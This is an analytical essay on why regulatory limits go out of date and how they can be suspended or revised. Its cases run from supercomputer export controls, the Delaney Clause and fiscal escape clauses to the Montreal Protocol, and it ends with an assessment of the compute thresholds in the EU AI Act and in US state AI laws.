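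American export controls on supercomputers failed in two of the five ways, one after the other. In 1991 the government defined a supercomputer as a machine capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations a second. Ordinary commercial computers soon passed that speed, so the government raised the limit six times, to 85 billion by the end of 2000, an average of about one doubling a year. Each increase corrected the scale for a while. But by the late 1990s buyers could link cheap computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so the speed of a single machine no longer indicated what its owner could calculate. No limit on single machines could have fixed that, yet the government kept using the same measure until 2006.

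A 1992 law on home recording failed because of a device its drafters had not foreseen. Congress expected digital tape recorders to become common and required royalties on their sale. The law's definition of a digital recording left out anything stored on a computer's hard drive. Record companies sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player, but less than seven years after the law passed, a federal appeals court held that it did not apply because the Rio copied music only from hard drives. The judges accepted that their reading would "effectively eviscerate" the law.

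Generative AI similarly surprised lawmakers. According to *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025), they had spent a decade designing rules around predictive systems, such as those that score loan applicants. Generative systems, which produce text and images, differ in their training, outputs and supply chains, so many of the assumptions behind those rules no longer hold.

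### Stopping at the limit

Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once officials use it for control. People now usually state *Goodhart's law* more broadly, as saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A year later the economist Robert Lucas made the related argument, known as the *Lucas critique*, that past data are a poor guide to the effects of a new policy. People made their past choices under the old policy and will choose differently under the new one.

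Suppose a new law requires a safety review, costing $3 million a year, at any site that stores more than 100 tonnes of a toxic gas. Last year's records list ten sites with between 100 and 160 tonnes and five with more, so the regulator expects 15 reviews. But each tonne is worth $50,000 a year to its owner, so a company with 120 tonnes can avoid the review by giving up 20 tonnes, which costs it only $1 million a year. All ten sites below 160 tonnes can save money this way, so their owners cut storage to 100 tonnes and the regulator conducts five reviews. The forecast failed because the records predate the law, when companies had no review to avoid by staying at 100 tonnes.

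The law has done some good so far, since ten sites now hold less gas. Now suppose companies can rent extra sites across the road for $200,000 each. The company with 120 tonnes moves 20 tonnes there and skips the review, and its neighbours are in as much danger as before. A company with 300 tonnes can do the same with two extra sites. If all 15 companies do this, the regulator conducts no reviews, and its records show no site in the country above the limit.

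In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded two limits at once, one on calculating speed and one on how fast a chip exchanges data with others. Nvidia slowed the data exchange on its best chips to stay within the second limit and sold the modified versions in China. The Commerce Department closed the gap a year later, as *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recounts. The commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, then promised to control any chip redesigned around a limit "the very next day".

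### A ban without a number

The Delaney Clause has run into most of these problems. In 1958 Congress began requiring companies to show that food additives were safe before selling them. The clause added that no additive is safe if it is "found to induce cancer when ingested by man or animal". Congress extended the ban to food colours in 1960. A scientific finding triggers the ban, with no minimum dose and no provision for exceptions.

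The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) at first called the clause redundant, because its own bill already required additives to be harmless. But Arthur Flemming, the cabinet secretary responsible for the FDA, defended the clause in 1960. *Delaney Lives! Reports of Delaney's Death Are Greatly Exaggerated* (Turner, 1998) quotes his argument. Scientists kept full discretion to decide whether a substance caused cancer in animals. Beyond that point, Flemming said, they had "no reliable basis" for judgment, because nobody knew how to set a safe dose of a carcinogen for people. In the simple model of rules and discretion, a fixed rule does better when officials cannot see the shock they are supposed to respond to, which is the situation Flemming described.

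In the 1950s, chemists could detect many substances in food only at around one part per million. A few decades later, they could detect parts per billion, and in some cases parts per trillion. Suppose that eating a substance at 10 parts per million for life would give cancer to one in every 1,000 people, and that the risk falls in proportion to the dose. At one part per million, the risk is 1 in 10,000, which is well worth preventing. At one part per trillion, it is 1 in 10 billion, or about one case if everyone on Earth ate the substance for life. For substances that get into food unintentionally, such as pesticide residues, a standard of "none" had therefore become up to a million times stricter without any vote in Congress.

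Laboratories also tested many more chemicals, often at doses far above anything people eat, and found that many caused cancer in rodents. In 1977 the FDA proposed banning saccharin because of tumours in rats. It had already taken another sweetener, cyclamate, off the market in 1969, so the ban would have left Americans, including diabetics, without any artificial sweetener. Congress imposed a moratorium on the ban, which it kept renewing, and required a warning label instead. The FDA formally dropped the proposal in 1991, and researchers later traced the tumours to a mechanism specific to rats.

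Nitrite was a harder case because it prevents botulism in cured meat, so an immediate ban might have caused more illness than it prevented. When a study in the late 1970s suggested that nitrite might cause cancer in animals, the FDA and the Department of Agriculture wanted permission to phase it out if the finding held up. The attorney general refused. Turner quotes his opinion that the two agencies alone could decide whether nitrite was a carcinogen, but that only Congress could let it stay if they decided it was. In 1980 the agencies concluded that the evidence was too weak. They may well have been right, but a rule that dictates the response gives officials a strong reason to avoid the finding that triggers it.

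### Risks too small to count

In the 1980s the FDA tried to read an exception into the clause. It approved two colours for which it estimated lifetime cancer risks of 1 in 9 million and 1 in 19 billion, and argued that the law allowed it to ignore risks so small. If all 240 million Americans at the time had faced those risks, the first colour would have caused about 27 cancers over their lifetimes and the second almost certainly none. A federal appeals court rejected the argument in 1987, holding that Congress had meant the clause to be "extraordinarily rigid".

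The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used the same argument for pesticides. *New Uniform Standards for Pesticide Residues in Food* (Mintzer and Osteen, 1997) explains that when the agency limited residues on raw crops, it could weigh public health against the need for an adequate and economical food supply, so it could permit some residue of a pesticide that caused cancer. Processed food could contain the same concentration, but the clause prohibited anything higher. If the limit for tomatoes was 5 parts per million, tomato paste with 6 was illegal, however small the risk.

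The National Research Council's *Regulating Pesticides in Food* (1987) called this the Delaney paradox and warned that a strict reading could keep out new pesticides safer than those already in use. In *Les v. Reilly* (1992), another appeals court nevertheless ruled that the EPA could not keep allowing four cancer-causing pesticides in processed foods just because it considered the risk trivial.

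Farm groups exaggerated when they predicted disaster. *The Nation's New Pesticide Law*, by the environmental advocacy group EWG, estimates that the clause affected perhaps 80 of 8,000 food uses of pesticides. Companies could also escape the clause. The makers of the fungicide mancozeb showed that raisins contained less of it than fresh grapes did, partly because processors wash them, and the EPA agreed that raisins needed no separate permission.

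In 1996 Congress removed pesticide residues from the clause, and the House voted 417–0 in favour. The new law set one standard for raw and processed food, a "reasonable certainty of no harm", which a committee report interpreted as a lifetime cancer risk of no more than one in a million. It also required an extra tenfold margin of safety for infants and children. Some consumer groups supported the change because it tightened the limits on raw food. One opponent in Vermont replied that "No Cancer" was a better rallying cry than "A Little Bit of Cancer". This is a fair point about enforcement, because the public can follow a ban more easily than a risk estimate.

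### The end of Red No. 3

The clause still covers additives and colours. In February 1990, the FDA refused to approve the dye Red No. 3 for cosmetics such as lipstick because it caused cancer in rats (FDA, 1990). The agency left in place a separate regulation approving the dye for food, so it remained legal in sweets and cake icing for another 35 years. The FDA revoked that approval in January 2025, after consumer groups petitioned it to apply the clause.

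The FDA did not think Red No. 3 was dangerous. FDA (2025) stated that the way the dye causes cancer in male rats does not occur in humans. Its order in the Federal Register (2025) cites studies that found no such cancers in female rats, mice, gerbils or dogs. The order estimates the highest human intake at 0.25 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. Rats showed no relevant thyroid effects at 35.8 milligrams, about 143 times as much. The FDA concluded that the dye met the ordinary safety standard but that the agency had to ban it anyway "as a matter of law". Food companies have until January 2027 to stop using it, and drug makers have another year.

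A company that uses the dye to check that medicated animal feed is evenly mixed objected to the ban. The objection automatically suspended the ban until the FDA rejected the objection, according to The Daily Intake's *FDA Denies Request for Public Hearing on Repeal of Authorizations*. The agency said the revocation did not depend on whether a particular use was safe. It applied the clause again last month, to a solvent in inks used to mark fruit and vegetables, as Food Safety Magazine's *FDA Revokes Authorizations for Certain Chemicals Used in Food Color Additives* (2026) reports.

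Peter Lurie, whose organisation led the petition against Red No. 3, sees the ban as a success for the clause. AJMC's *FDA Bans Red No. 3 Artificial Dye in Food, Ingested Drugs* (2025) quotes him as saying that the FDA had "failed to ban" the dye for years and so had a motive to call the risk small. The clause did force a decision that officials had put off, but only after outsiders petitioned. That was 35 years after the agency made the finding that should have triggered the ban, though the delay harmed nobody if the FDA's science is right.

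The FDA's early record is better evidence for limiting its discretion. After 1958 the agency exempted substances that scientists generally recognized as safe. It sent a list of about 200 substances to 900 scientists, of whom 350 replied and 194 endorsed the whole list. Turner notes that the FDA dismissed some scientists' complaints about cyclamate and safrole, a flavouring, and later had to act against both.

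Banning Red No. 3 probably prevents no cancer, so the clause is misspecified if prevention was Congress's aim. But if Congress wanted to stop officials from deciding how much cancer risk the public should accept, the clause is working as designed, and Turner defends it for roughly that reason. This defence was stronger in 1958. *The 37 year history of the Delaney Clause* (1996) points out that research has since explained the main ways chemicals cause cancer, so officials now often have the basis for judgment that Flemming said they lacked.

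### Judgment without data

Discretion can also fail when conditions change. When a brain disease called BSE appeared in British cattle in 1986, officials had discretion over how to respond, but nobody knew whether it could infect people. The nearest precedent was scrapie, a similar disease that sheep had carried for centuries without any known harm to people who ate them. In 1989 an expert working party judged the risk to humans remote but warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if it was wrong. The government banned the riskiest offal from food that year but kept assuring the public that beef was safe. In 1996 scientists linked BSE to a fatal human disease, which has since killed 178 people in Britain. Officials could not have set a sound numerical limit either, because they would have had to base it on the same precedent.

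American food regulators have sometimes not known about the ingredients they were supposed to judge. For nearly 70 years, companies have been able to decide for themselves that a new ingredient is generally recognized as safe and sell it without telling the FDA (Kim 2026, *What additives are in your food?*). Critics blame this policy for thousands of unvetted ingredients (Perrone 2026). In 2022 a meal-delivery company recalled a product containing tara flour, made from the seeds of a South American tree, after about 400 reports of illness, some involving liver damage. The FDA did not ask for records showing that the company had judged the flour safe until after the recall. The agency then took about two more years to conclude that tara flour was an unapproved additive.

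In August 2026 the FDA proposed requiring companies to notify it of such ingredients. Marler Blog (2026), by a lawyer whose clients include people who ate the recalled product, argues that the proposal would not have stopped that product from being sold. Officials would have known the flour was on sale, but hardly anyone had eaten it before, so they would have had little evidence of their own to challenge the company's judgment.

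## How can a rule be suspended or revised without losing its force?

When a rule no longer suits current conditions, officials can suspend it until conditions return to normal or revise it permanently. Both options are risky because people who want to escape a sound limit will also say that it is out of date. A workable rule therefore needs some way to tell a real emergency from a false claim of one, and a revision procedure that people who gain from delay cannot easily block.

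### An escape clause that someone checks

Halac and Yared (2020), in *Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification*, worked out when a rule should have an escape clause. As in their other models, the official knows the true need for spending and wants to spend more than it justifies. In this model, the rule's writer can also pay to have the official's claim checked. If checking is cheap enough, the best rule is a spending limit with an escape clause. The official chooses freely up to the limit but must submit to a check to exceed it, and then gets exactly what the need justifies.

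Suppose a government needs to spend 100 in a normal year and 150 in an emergency, which happens one year in ten, and always wants to spend a quarter more than it needs. Each unit of wasted spending costs the public 1, and each unit of unmet need costs 2. A rigid limit of 100 leaves the government 50 short in an emergency, which costs 100, or 10 a year on average. A limit of 150 covers the emergency but lets the government spend 125 in normal years, which costs 22.5 a year on average. With a limit of 100 and an escape clause that opens after a check costing 5, the average cost falls to 0.5 a year.

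The government has no reason to ask for a check in a normal year, since the check would reveal a need of 100, which it may spend anyway. But if it could declare an emergency without a check, it would do so every year and spend 125 in normal years and 187.5 in emergencies. The average cost would be 26.25, far higher than under a rule with no exceptions.

If a check cost more than 100, the rigid limit would be better in this example. When needs can take any value, expensive checks can also lead to an arrangement in which only medium-sized requests are checked and some very large ones are not. Suppose the rule lets a government spend 200 unchecked. A government that needs 100 and would like 125 wants far less than 200, so it stays within the limit. One that needs 180 and would like 225 will take the 200, because a check would get it only 180. The public wastes 20, which may be less than a check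 would cost.

This arrangement depends on a promise that the legislature will find hard to keep. When it sees a government take the 200, it knows that the true need is probably lower, so it will want to cut the amount, perhaps to 160. But a government that needs 120 and would like 150 would take 160, though it would not have taken 200. Halac and Yared show that a limit with an escape clause is always best if rule-makers cannot commit to outcomes they will regret once they know who asked for a check and what it found. Few legislatures can make such commitments, so a limit with an escape clause is usually the design to consider.

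### Fifty suspensions in one year

More than two thirds of fiscal rules had an escape clause by the end of 2024, more than double the share in 2000, according to Alonso and colleagues. Governments seldom used them before the pandemic, with fewer than two active in an average year from 2010 to 2019. In 2020, about 50 countries activated a clause or suspended a rule. Clauses were still active in 36 countries in 2023 and in 10 in 2024.

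Hardly anyone would dispute that 2020 was an emergency, but it is harder to say when it ended. The EU kept its rules suspended through 2023, citing the war in Ukraine. Iceland first suspended its rules after an airline went bankrupt, and later extended the suspension through 2025 because of the pandemic.

Countries check these claims in different ways. Some clauses require a measurable event outside the government's control, such as a fall in growth of a stated size. Grenada, Kenya and Mongolia require parliament's approval, which is a weak check where the government has a majority. Ireland and Panama consider their fiscal council's opinion. A hurricane is easier to verify than most emergencies, and the Bahamas and Grenada have both activated their clauses after one.

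The return to a suspended limit has weaker safeguards than the suspension itself. Few clauses require the government to publish a plan for returning to the limit, and some set no end date. Among clauses with an end date, the average length of a suspension rose from 1 year in 2000 to 1.7 years in 2024. Many governments remained above their deficit limits even after the suspension ended.

Lenders seem to distinguish a lawful suspension from a broken promise. Aguilera-Torres, Talbot Wright Siraqyan and Villena (2025), in *Fiscal rules, escape clauses, and credit markets*, studied 56 countries from 1985 to 2015 and found that escape clauses reduced government borrowing costs during financial crises and softened the fall in bank lending. Governments that exceeded their limits without a clause got no such benefit. This fits the theory, although countries that write careful clauses may also be better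 run.

Ulloa-Suárez, Valencia and Guerra (2025), in *Flexible Boundaries*, found that activating an escape clause lowered risk premiums for two to twelve months and also lowered debt relative to GDP. The lower debt ratio is surprising because a suspension is meant to permit more borrowing. Emergency spending may have protected GDP enough to improve the ratio, but governments that activated a clause may also have differed from the others in ways the comparison did not account for.

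Refusing to suspend a rule has costs too. Andrian, Rodriguez and Valencia (2026), in *The Cost of Credibility*, examined countries that cut their deficits while lenders were already nervous. They put the recession cost at 7.9 percentage points under stringent fiscal rules and 2.0 under more flexible ones.

### Deciding the way back in advance

A correction mechanism can supply the return plan that most escape clauses lack. About 40 percent of countries with fiscal rules had one in 2024, up from 4 percent in 2000. They are much less common in poorer countries, at 30 percent of emerging economies and 10 percent of low-income ones. Many of these mechanisms only require the government to write a report or a plan, which it can then ignore.

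*Fiscal Rules, Robust Correction Mechanisms, and Sovereign Spreads* (Acalin, Martinez and Roch, 2025) examines a stricter kind of correction mechanism, which names the corrective measures in advance. It identifies only six countries that have one: Armenia, Costa Rica, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Poland and Slovakia. Costa Rica ties the permitted growth of public spending to GDP growth over the previous four years, and the permitted rate falls as debt rises. Once debt passes 60 percent of GDP, the limit covers all spending and restricts increases in pensions and public salaries. Those restrictions are unpopular, so politicians have a reason to keep debt below that level.

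Acalin and colleagues estimated the effect by comparing each country with a *synthetic control*, a weighted average of other countries whose spreads had followed the same path before the legislature approved the rule. The spread is the extra interest a government pays compared with a very safe borrower. After a year, the median spread was about 25 percent lower than in the synthetic control. A country with the group's initial average spread of 3 percentage points would save 0.75 points, or $75 million a year on $10 billion of new debt. When the researchers pretended that other countries had adopted such a rule, they rarely found an average effect as large.

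Six countries are too few to establish the size of the effect. The estimate fell to about 20 percent under three alternative methods, and to about 10 percent when the researchers removed the most heavily weighted country from each comparison. Slovakia's result was not statistically significant on its own. Spreads in Armenia and Cyprus had started falling before the rule passed, perhaps because lenders expected it. Costa Rica received IMF loans from 2020, which may also have affected its spreads. Lower spreads also show only that lenders expected more discipline, not that governments delivered it.

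A rule can require strict corrections and still have an escape clause. Armenia used its clause in 2020–21, when debt passed 60 percent of GDP during the pandemic and a war.

### Tightening the Montreal Protocol

Suspending a rule does not help when its limit is wrong. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the best example of a technology rule whose drafters expected to revise it. Its first targets were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, and halons, used in fire extinguishers. The treaty counts each chemical by its tonnage multiplied by its ozone-depleting potential, so 10 tonnes of a substance with a potential of 0.1 count as 1 tonne.

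The original *Montreal Protocol* (EUR-Lex) scheduled a cut in CFC consumption to half its 1986 level. The cut would apply automatically unless two thirds of the countries voting, representing at least two thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. Companies that wanted to keep selling CFCs could therefore gain nothing from deadlock.

The treaty also has two procedures for later changes. An *adjustment* changes the limits on chemicals already listed or revises their ozone-depleting potentials. Under the *Montreal Protocol* as amended, governments base adjustments on scientific assessments, receive proposals six months ahead and try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide. An adjustment binds every member without ratification, normally six months after formal notice.

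Adding a chemical to the treaty takes an *amendment*, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The 1997 amendment needed twenty ratifications to take effect, and then bound each remaining country 90 days after it ratified (University of Oregon, 1997). An amendment can take much longer than an adjustment to take effect. Governments agreed on one of each in London in June 1990. The adjustment took effect the following March, and the amendment in August 1992. The United States did not ratify a 2016 amendment on hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced many of the older chemicals, until 2022.

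An adjustment originally needed a two-thirds majority that represented at least half of all consumption, so a few large consumers could block it. Under the London amendment, published by the UN Environment Programme, the two-thirds majority must instead include a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others. If 100 developing countries and 50 others vote, an adjustment needs 100 votes, including at least 51 from the first group and 26 from the second. In practice, governments have adopted adjustments by consensus, but the possibility of a vote makes holding out less useful.

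UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* shows that governments have adopted adjustments at seven meetings. The 1990 adjustment replaced the 50 percent cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and the 1992 adjustment brought the date forward to 1996 for richer countries. In 1995, governments lowered a percentage used to calculate the cap on hydrochlorofluorocarbons, another group of substitutes, from 3.1 to 2.8. Adjustments can also relax the rules, as in 2018, when governments allowed limited further use of hydrochlorofluorocarbons for purposes such as servicing fire-suppression equipment.

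The ozone layer is healing and should recover by around the middle of the century, according to the United Nations (2018). The adjustment procedure contributed to this recovery, because the original 50 percent cut would have left large emissions in place. But conditions were also unusually favourable. Scientists could measure the ozone layer directly, chemical companies found substitutes, and richer countries helped poorer ones pay for the change. The procedure let governments act quickly once they agreed, but it would have done much less if the substitutes had been expensive or the science disputed.

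### Who can block an update?

Legislators have several other ways to keep a limit current. The table includes the Montreal Protocol's automatic cut as a fifth method.

| Method | Who can block a change | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Indexing to prices, output or another statistic | Nobody, short of changing the formula | The limit moves with the index |
| Sunset date | Anyone who can stop a renewal vote | The rule expires |
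| Scheduled review | The agency, by reviewing late or keeping the old limit | The old limit stays, unless a court enforces the deadline |
| Delegated update | The body with the power to update, and any body with a veto over it | The old limit stays |
| Scheduled tightening | Only a majority large enough to cancel it | The limit tightens |

Indexing is the hardest form of revision to obstruct, but it handles only changes that the drafters foresaw. Linking the American nuclear waste fee to inflation would have preserved its value but would not have produced a repository. Indexing also doesn't help when a rule relies on a proxy that no longer tracks the risk.

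A sunset date forces legislators to look at a rule again, but it also lets opponents of a safety limit end it easily, by preventing a vote. The effect reverses if the date applies to an exception. When Congress suspended the saccharin ban for a limited time, supporters of the suspension had to keep winning renewals, and a failure to renew would have brought the ban back. Letting exceptions expire is therefore safer than letting limits expire when a hazard's harm comes late.

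Delegated updates, like those Montana's transportation commission makes to speed limits, work well for technical figures that need frequent changes. The European Commission can likewise change the compute threshold in the EU's AI law without new legislation. But a delegate under pressure can leave an outdated limit in place or loosen a sound one. Requiring published evidence for each change makes loosening harder, but it doesn't force the delegate to update an outdated limit.

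### Five cases out of thirty-two

IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018), a conference report, describes scheduled reviews as a response to the "pacing problem", the difficulty of keeping regulation up to date with changes in science, technology and society. Governments have promised such reviews far more often than they have carried them out.

McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, collected 32 American initiatives for revising old rules, mostly in health, safety and the environment. To qualify as *planned adaptation*, a programme had to both commit in advance to re-examining a policy and systematically seek new evidence for the review. Only five qualified: air pollution limits, aviation safety, monitoring of drugs after approval, and nutrition standards for people and for animals. Six of the rejected cases were agency promises to review rules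 every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any agency had kept them. Their search was informal, so they may have missed some successes.

The air pollution programme is the most developed. Since 1977, the law has required the EPA to review its limits on major pollutants every five years. The agency has often been late, and it began several reviews only after opponents sued and courts ordered it to proceed. Even so, a statutory deadline was more useful than an agency's promise, because outsiders could enforce it.

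Those reviews changed what the EPA measured as well as the limits it set. The agency at first measured all airborne particles together, which gave a lot of weight to visible smoke. When research linked smaller particles more closely to illness, it switched to particles under 10 micrometres across, and later added a limit for those under 2.5. Replacing a poor proxy requires evidence that an index or a sunset date cannot supply. Congress then added money for particle research, which supported a ten-year programme to inform later reviews.

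All five programmes separate the people who assess the evidence from those who change the rule. After cargo doors on some DC-10 aircraft failed in flight, critics accused the FAA of resisting the accident investigators' recommendations. Congress then made the investigators, the National Transportation Safety Board, fully independent of the transport department. The board cannot rewrite aviation rules, but the responsible authorities have adopted more than 80 percent of its safety recommendations across all forms of transport. An independent body can influence a rule without the power to change it, although it may avoid recommending changes it knows the authorities will reject.

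Agencies had their own reasons to dislike planned adaptation. They worried that companies would resent complying with a rule that might soon change, that reversals would look weak, and that reviewing old rules would use up money they needed for new ones. McCray and colleagues found that the pressure to review generally came from outside the agency, often from Congress.

Companies may object as well. Morgan (2014) describes a proposal to review the rules for storing carbon dioxide underground every eight years, using evidence from projects around the world. An industry group was alarmed and asked for certainty, but accepted the idea once the researchers explained that changes would apply only to new licences, except where there was a major risk.

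That compromise protects investment but can leave old equipment under old limits for a long time. A storage site that operates for forty years could pass through five reviews without any change to its licence. The exception for major risks would let regulators intervene sooner, but they would first have to show that a risk was major, probably over the objections of the company that would pay to fix it.

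## How well do the compute thresholds in AI laws hold up?

Legislators writing the first AI laws needed a way to pick out a few powerful models from the thousands trained each year. Most chose training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. American export controls on supercomputers had relied on a similar measure, operations per second, and officials had to keep raising the limit.

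### What the number counts

An AI model is largely a set of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts them as the model works through data broken into small pieces called tokens. A common approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁵ FLOP. A good AI chip from 2023 performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so it would need almost 800 years to train this model. A cluster of 100,000 such chips would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in three days and 10²⁶ FLOP in a month.

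*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains why these thresholds appeal to lawmakers. Training any model requires compute, and regulators can verify the amount afterwards. Developers can also estimate it before they start, whereas test results are available only once the model exists. Because large training runs cost millions of dollars, a high threshold exempts universities and small companies.

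Compute also roughly tracks ability. A model's average prediction error falls smoothly as compute grows, but particular skills can appear suddenly. Versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, could hardly do arithmetic if they were trained with less than about 2 × 10²² FLOP. A compute threshold can therefore identify models that may have surprising abilities, even if no one has named those abilities in advance.

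Whether a model crosses a compute threshold can depend on which work is counted. Most published estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from broad data. *Recital 111* of the EU's AI Act also counts the compute used for anything else a developer does to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and generating artificial training data. A model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training and 3 × 10²⁴ of later work would total 1.1 × 10²⁵ by the EU's method, which is over the 10²⁵ threshold, even though the usual estimate would put it under.

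### A temporary number that became law

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 created the first compute threshold. Developers had to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or more than 10²³ if the data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. No publicly known model had reached 10²⁶ by then. OpenAI's GPT-4, one of the largest at the time, probably used about 2 × 10²⁵.

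*Beyond FLOPs*, an article by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, two lawyers at the firm Cravath, reports that the administration meant these figures to be temporary. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but by then the California legislature had copied the larger figure, 10²⁶, into a bill, SB 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in September 2024, partly on the grounds that small, specialised models could be as dangerous as large ones. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same figure but mostly requires disclosure. New York and Illinois then adopted the figure too. *Beyond FLOPs* notes that neither the EU nor the American authorities explained why they chose their numbers.

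California did not keep the lower threshold for biological data. SB 53 covers only models designed for general use, so it excludes specialised biology models regardless of how much compute was used to train them. The US Treasury's rules on investment in Chinese AI companies do include a separate threshold for biological data. They ban certain deals involving models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10²⁴ if the training data is mainly biological, and require notice of others above 10²³.

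The federal government has since gone back to relying on an official's judgment. A Trump administration order on a voluntary scheme for frontier models, the most advanced ones, sets no compute threshold and leaves the decision to the director of the National Security Agency, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

### Four laws, two lines

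Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and therefore to pose systemic risk. Article 52 gives the provider two weeks to notify the European Commission. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, but it has to supply the evidence, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It can consider how many people use the model, how autonomously the model works and what tools it can use. After six months, a provider with new reasons can ask the Commission to reassess a designation.

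All providers of general-purpose models have to document them. Providers of models in the systemic-risk class must also assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

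The American state laws use additional numerical thresholds where the EU relies on the Commission's judgment. California reserves its fuller duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the other two states use the same figure, and that only Illinois requires a yearly outside audit. Revenue is a questionable guide to danger because a start-up can spend several hundred million dollars of investors' money on training before it sells anything.

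| Law | Line | Main consequences | Who can move the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the Commission, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | The Commission, unless the European Parliament or the member states object |
| California, SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish transparency reports; above $500 million in revenue, also publish a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | The legislature |
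| New York, RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million in compute costs, or distilled from such a model | Safety and reporting duties from January 2027 | The legislature |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Disclosure from January 2027; above $500 million in revenue, a safety framework and yearly audits from January 2028 | The legislature |

New York's cost test raises the effective compute threshold as computing gets cheaper, even if the law isn't amended. With the 2023 chip, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours, which cost $139 million at $2 an hour. If the price falls to $1, the same run costs $69 million and no longer meets the $100 million test. The developer would then need about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP to qualify. According to KPMG (2026), New York also exempts accredited universities doing academic research, while the other two states do not.

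None of the four compute figures has changed since its law passed. California is the first of the states due for a review. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to assess by 1 January 2027 whether the definition of a frontier model still fits the technology. The department can recommend a new figure, but the legislature would have to enact it.

### The Commission's open decision

The European Commission could act much faster. Under Article 51, it "shall" amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, but the Commission judges when a change is necessary.

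The European Commission has been considering a revision of the AI Act's compute threshold for well over a year. In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would brief member states on its plans that September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. That October, the Commission published a set of outside studies, including one on compute thresholds (European Commission, 2025). *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported that an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026.

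Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still had not committed to an update by April 2026. In July, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Union, 2026) amended the AI Act, postponing the obligations for high-risk systems but leaving Articles 51 and 52 unchanged. The consolidated text of 27 July still sets the threshold at 10²⁵, and the Commission has announced no change since. When the scientific panel discussed its first work on 23 November, the topics included testing methods, cyber risk and loss of control, but not the threshold (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*).

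This delay brings more companies under the law every month, whereas forbearance spared American thrifts. As a result, the Commission's staff have to spread their attention over models that nobody considers the most advanced.

### How many models are over each line?

When EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023, only a couple of known models exceeded it. By mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI, had identified more than 30 that did. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months.

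Far fewer models have passed 10²⁶. Crowell & Moring, writing after Illinois enacted its law, put the number at "only a handful" and cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The 2030 figure matches Epoch AI's projection, which started from a few such models in 2025. Epoch AI warned that the threshold could become hard to operate within several years. Growth from 30 to 200 in three years would almost double the count every year.

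All these counts are estimates, because developers often keep their training compute secret. To find models above 10²⁵ that it might have missed, Epoch looked for any that scored at least as well on common tests as the weakest model known to exceed that threshold. This method works less well as training becomes more efficient, because a model can then reach the same score with much less compute. It also misses models that a company uses only internally.

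### The same ability for less compute

Research cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* found that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months, or increasing it about 2.5-fold each year. At that rate, a model trained with just under 10²⁶ FLOP after three years would match one that needed 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP at the start.

The nine-month figure comes from older models, and progress may be considerably faster now. The table shows how much depends on the rate.

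| Yearly fall in the compute needed | What a model just under 10²⁶ FLOP matches after three years | Years until 10²⁵ FLOP achieves what first took 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 2.5 |
| 3-fold | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | 2.1 |
| 5-fold | 1.25 × 10²⁸ | 1.4 |
| 10-fold | 10²⁹ | 1 |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a developer in 2029 could stay below the American compute threshold with a model as capable as one that would take 16 times that threshold to train today.

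The thresholds may erode less than the table suggests. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new techniques help large training runs much more than small ones. To illustrate with invented numbers, a technique might make a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient but a run of 10²⁰ FLOP only 10% more efficient. If that pattern is common, a rate measured on the largest models overstates how quickly small developers can catch up. The argument applies less to a company training at 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would get nearly the full benefit.

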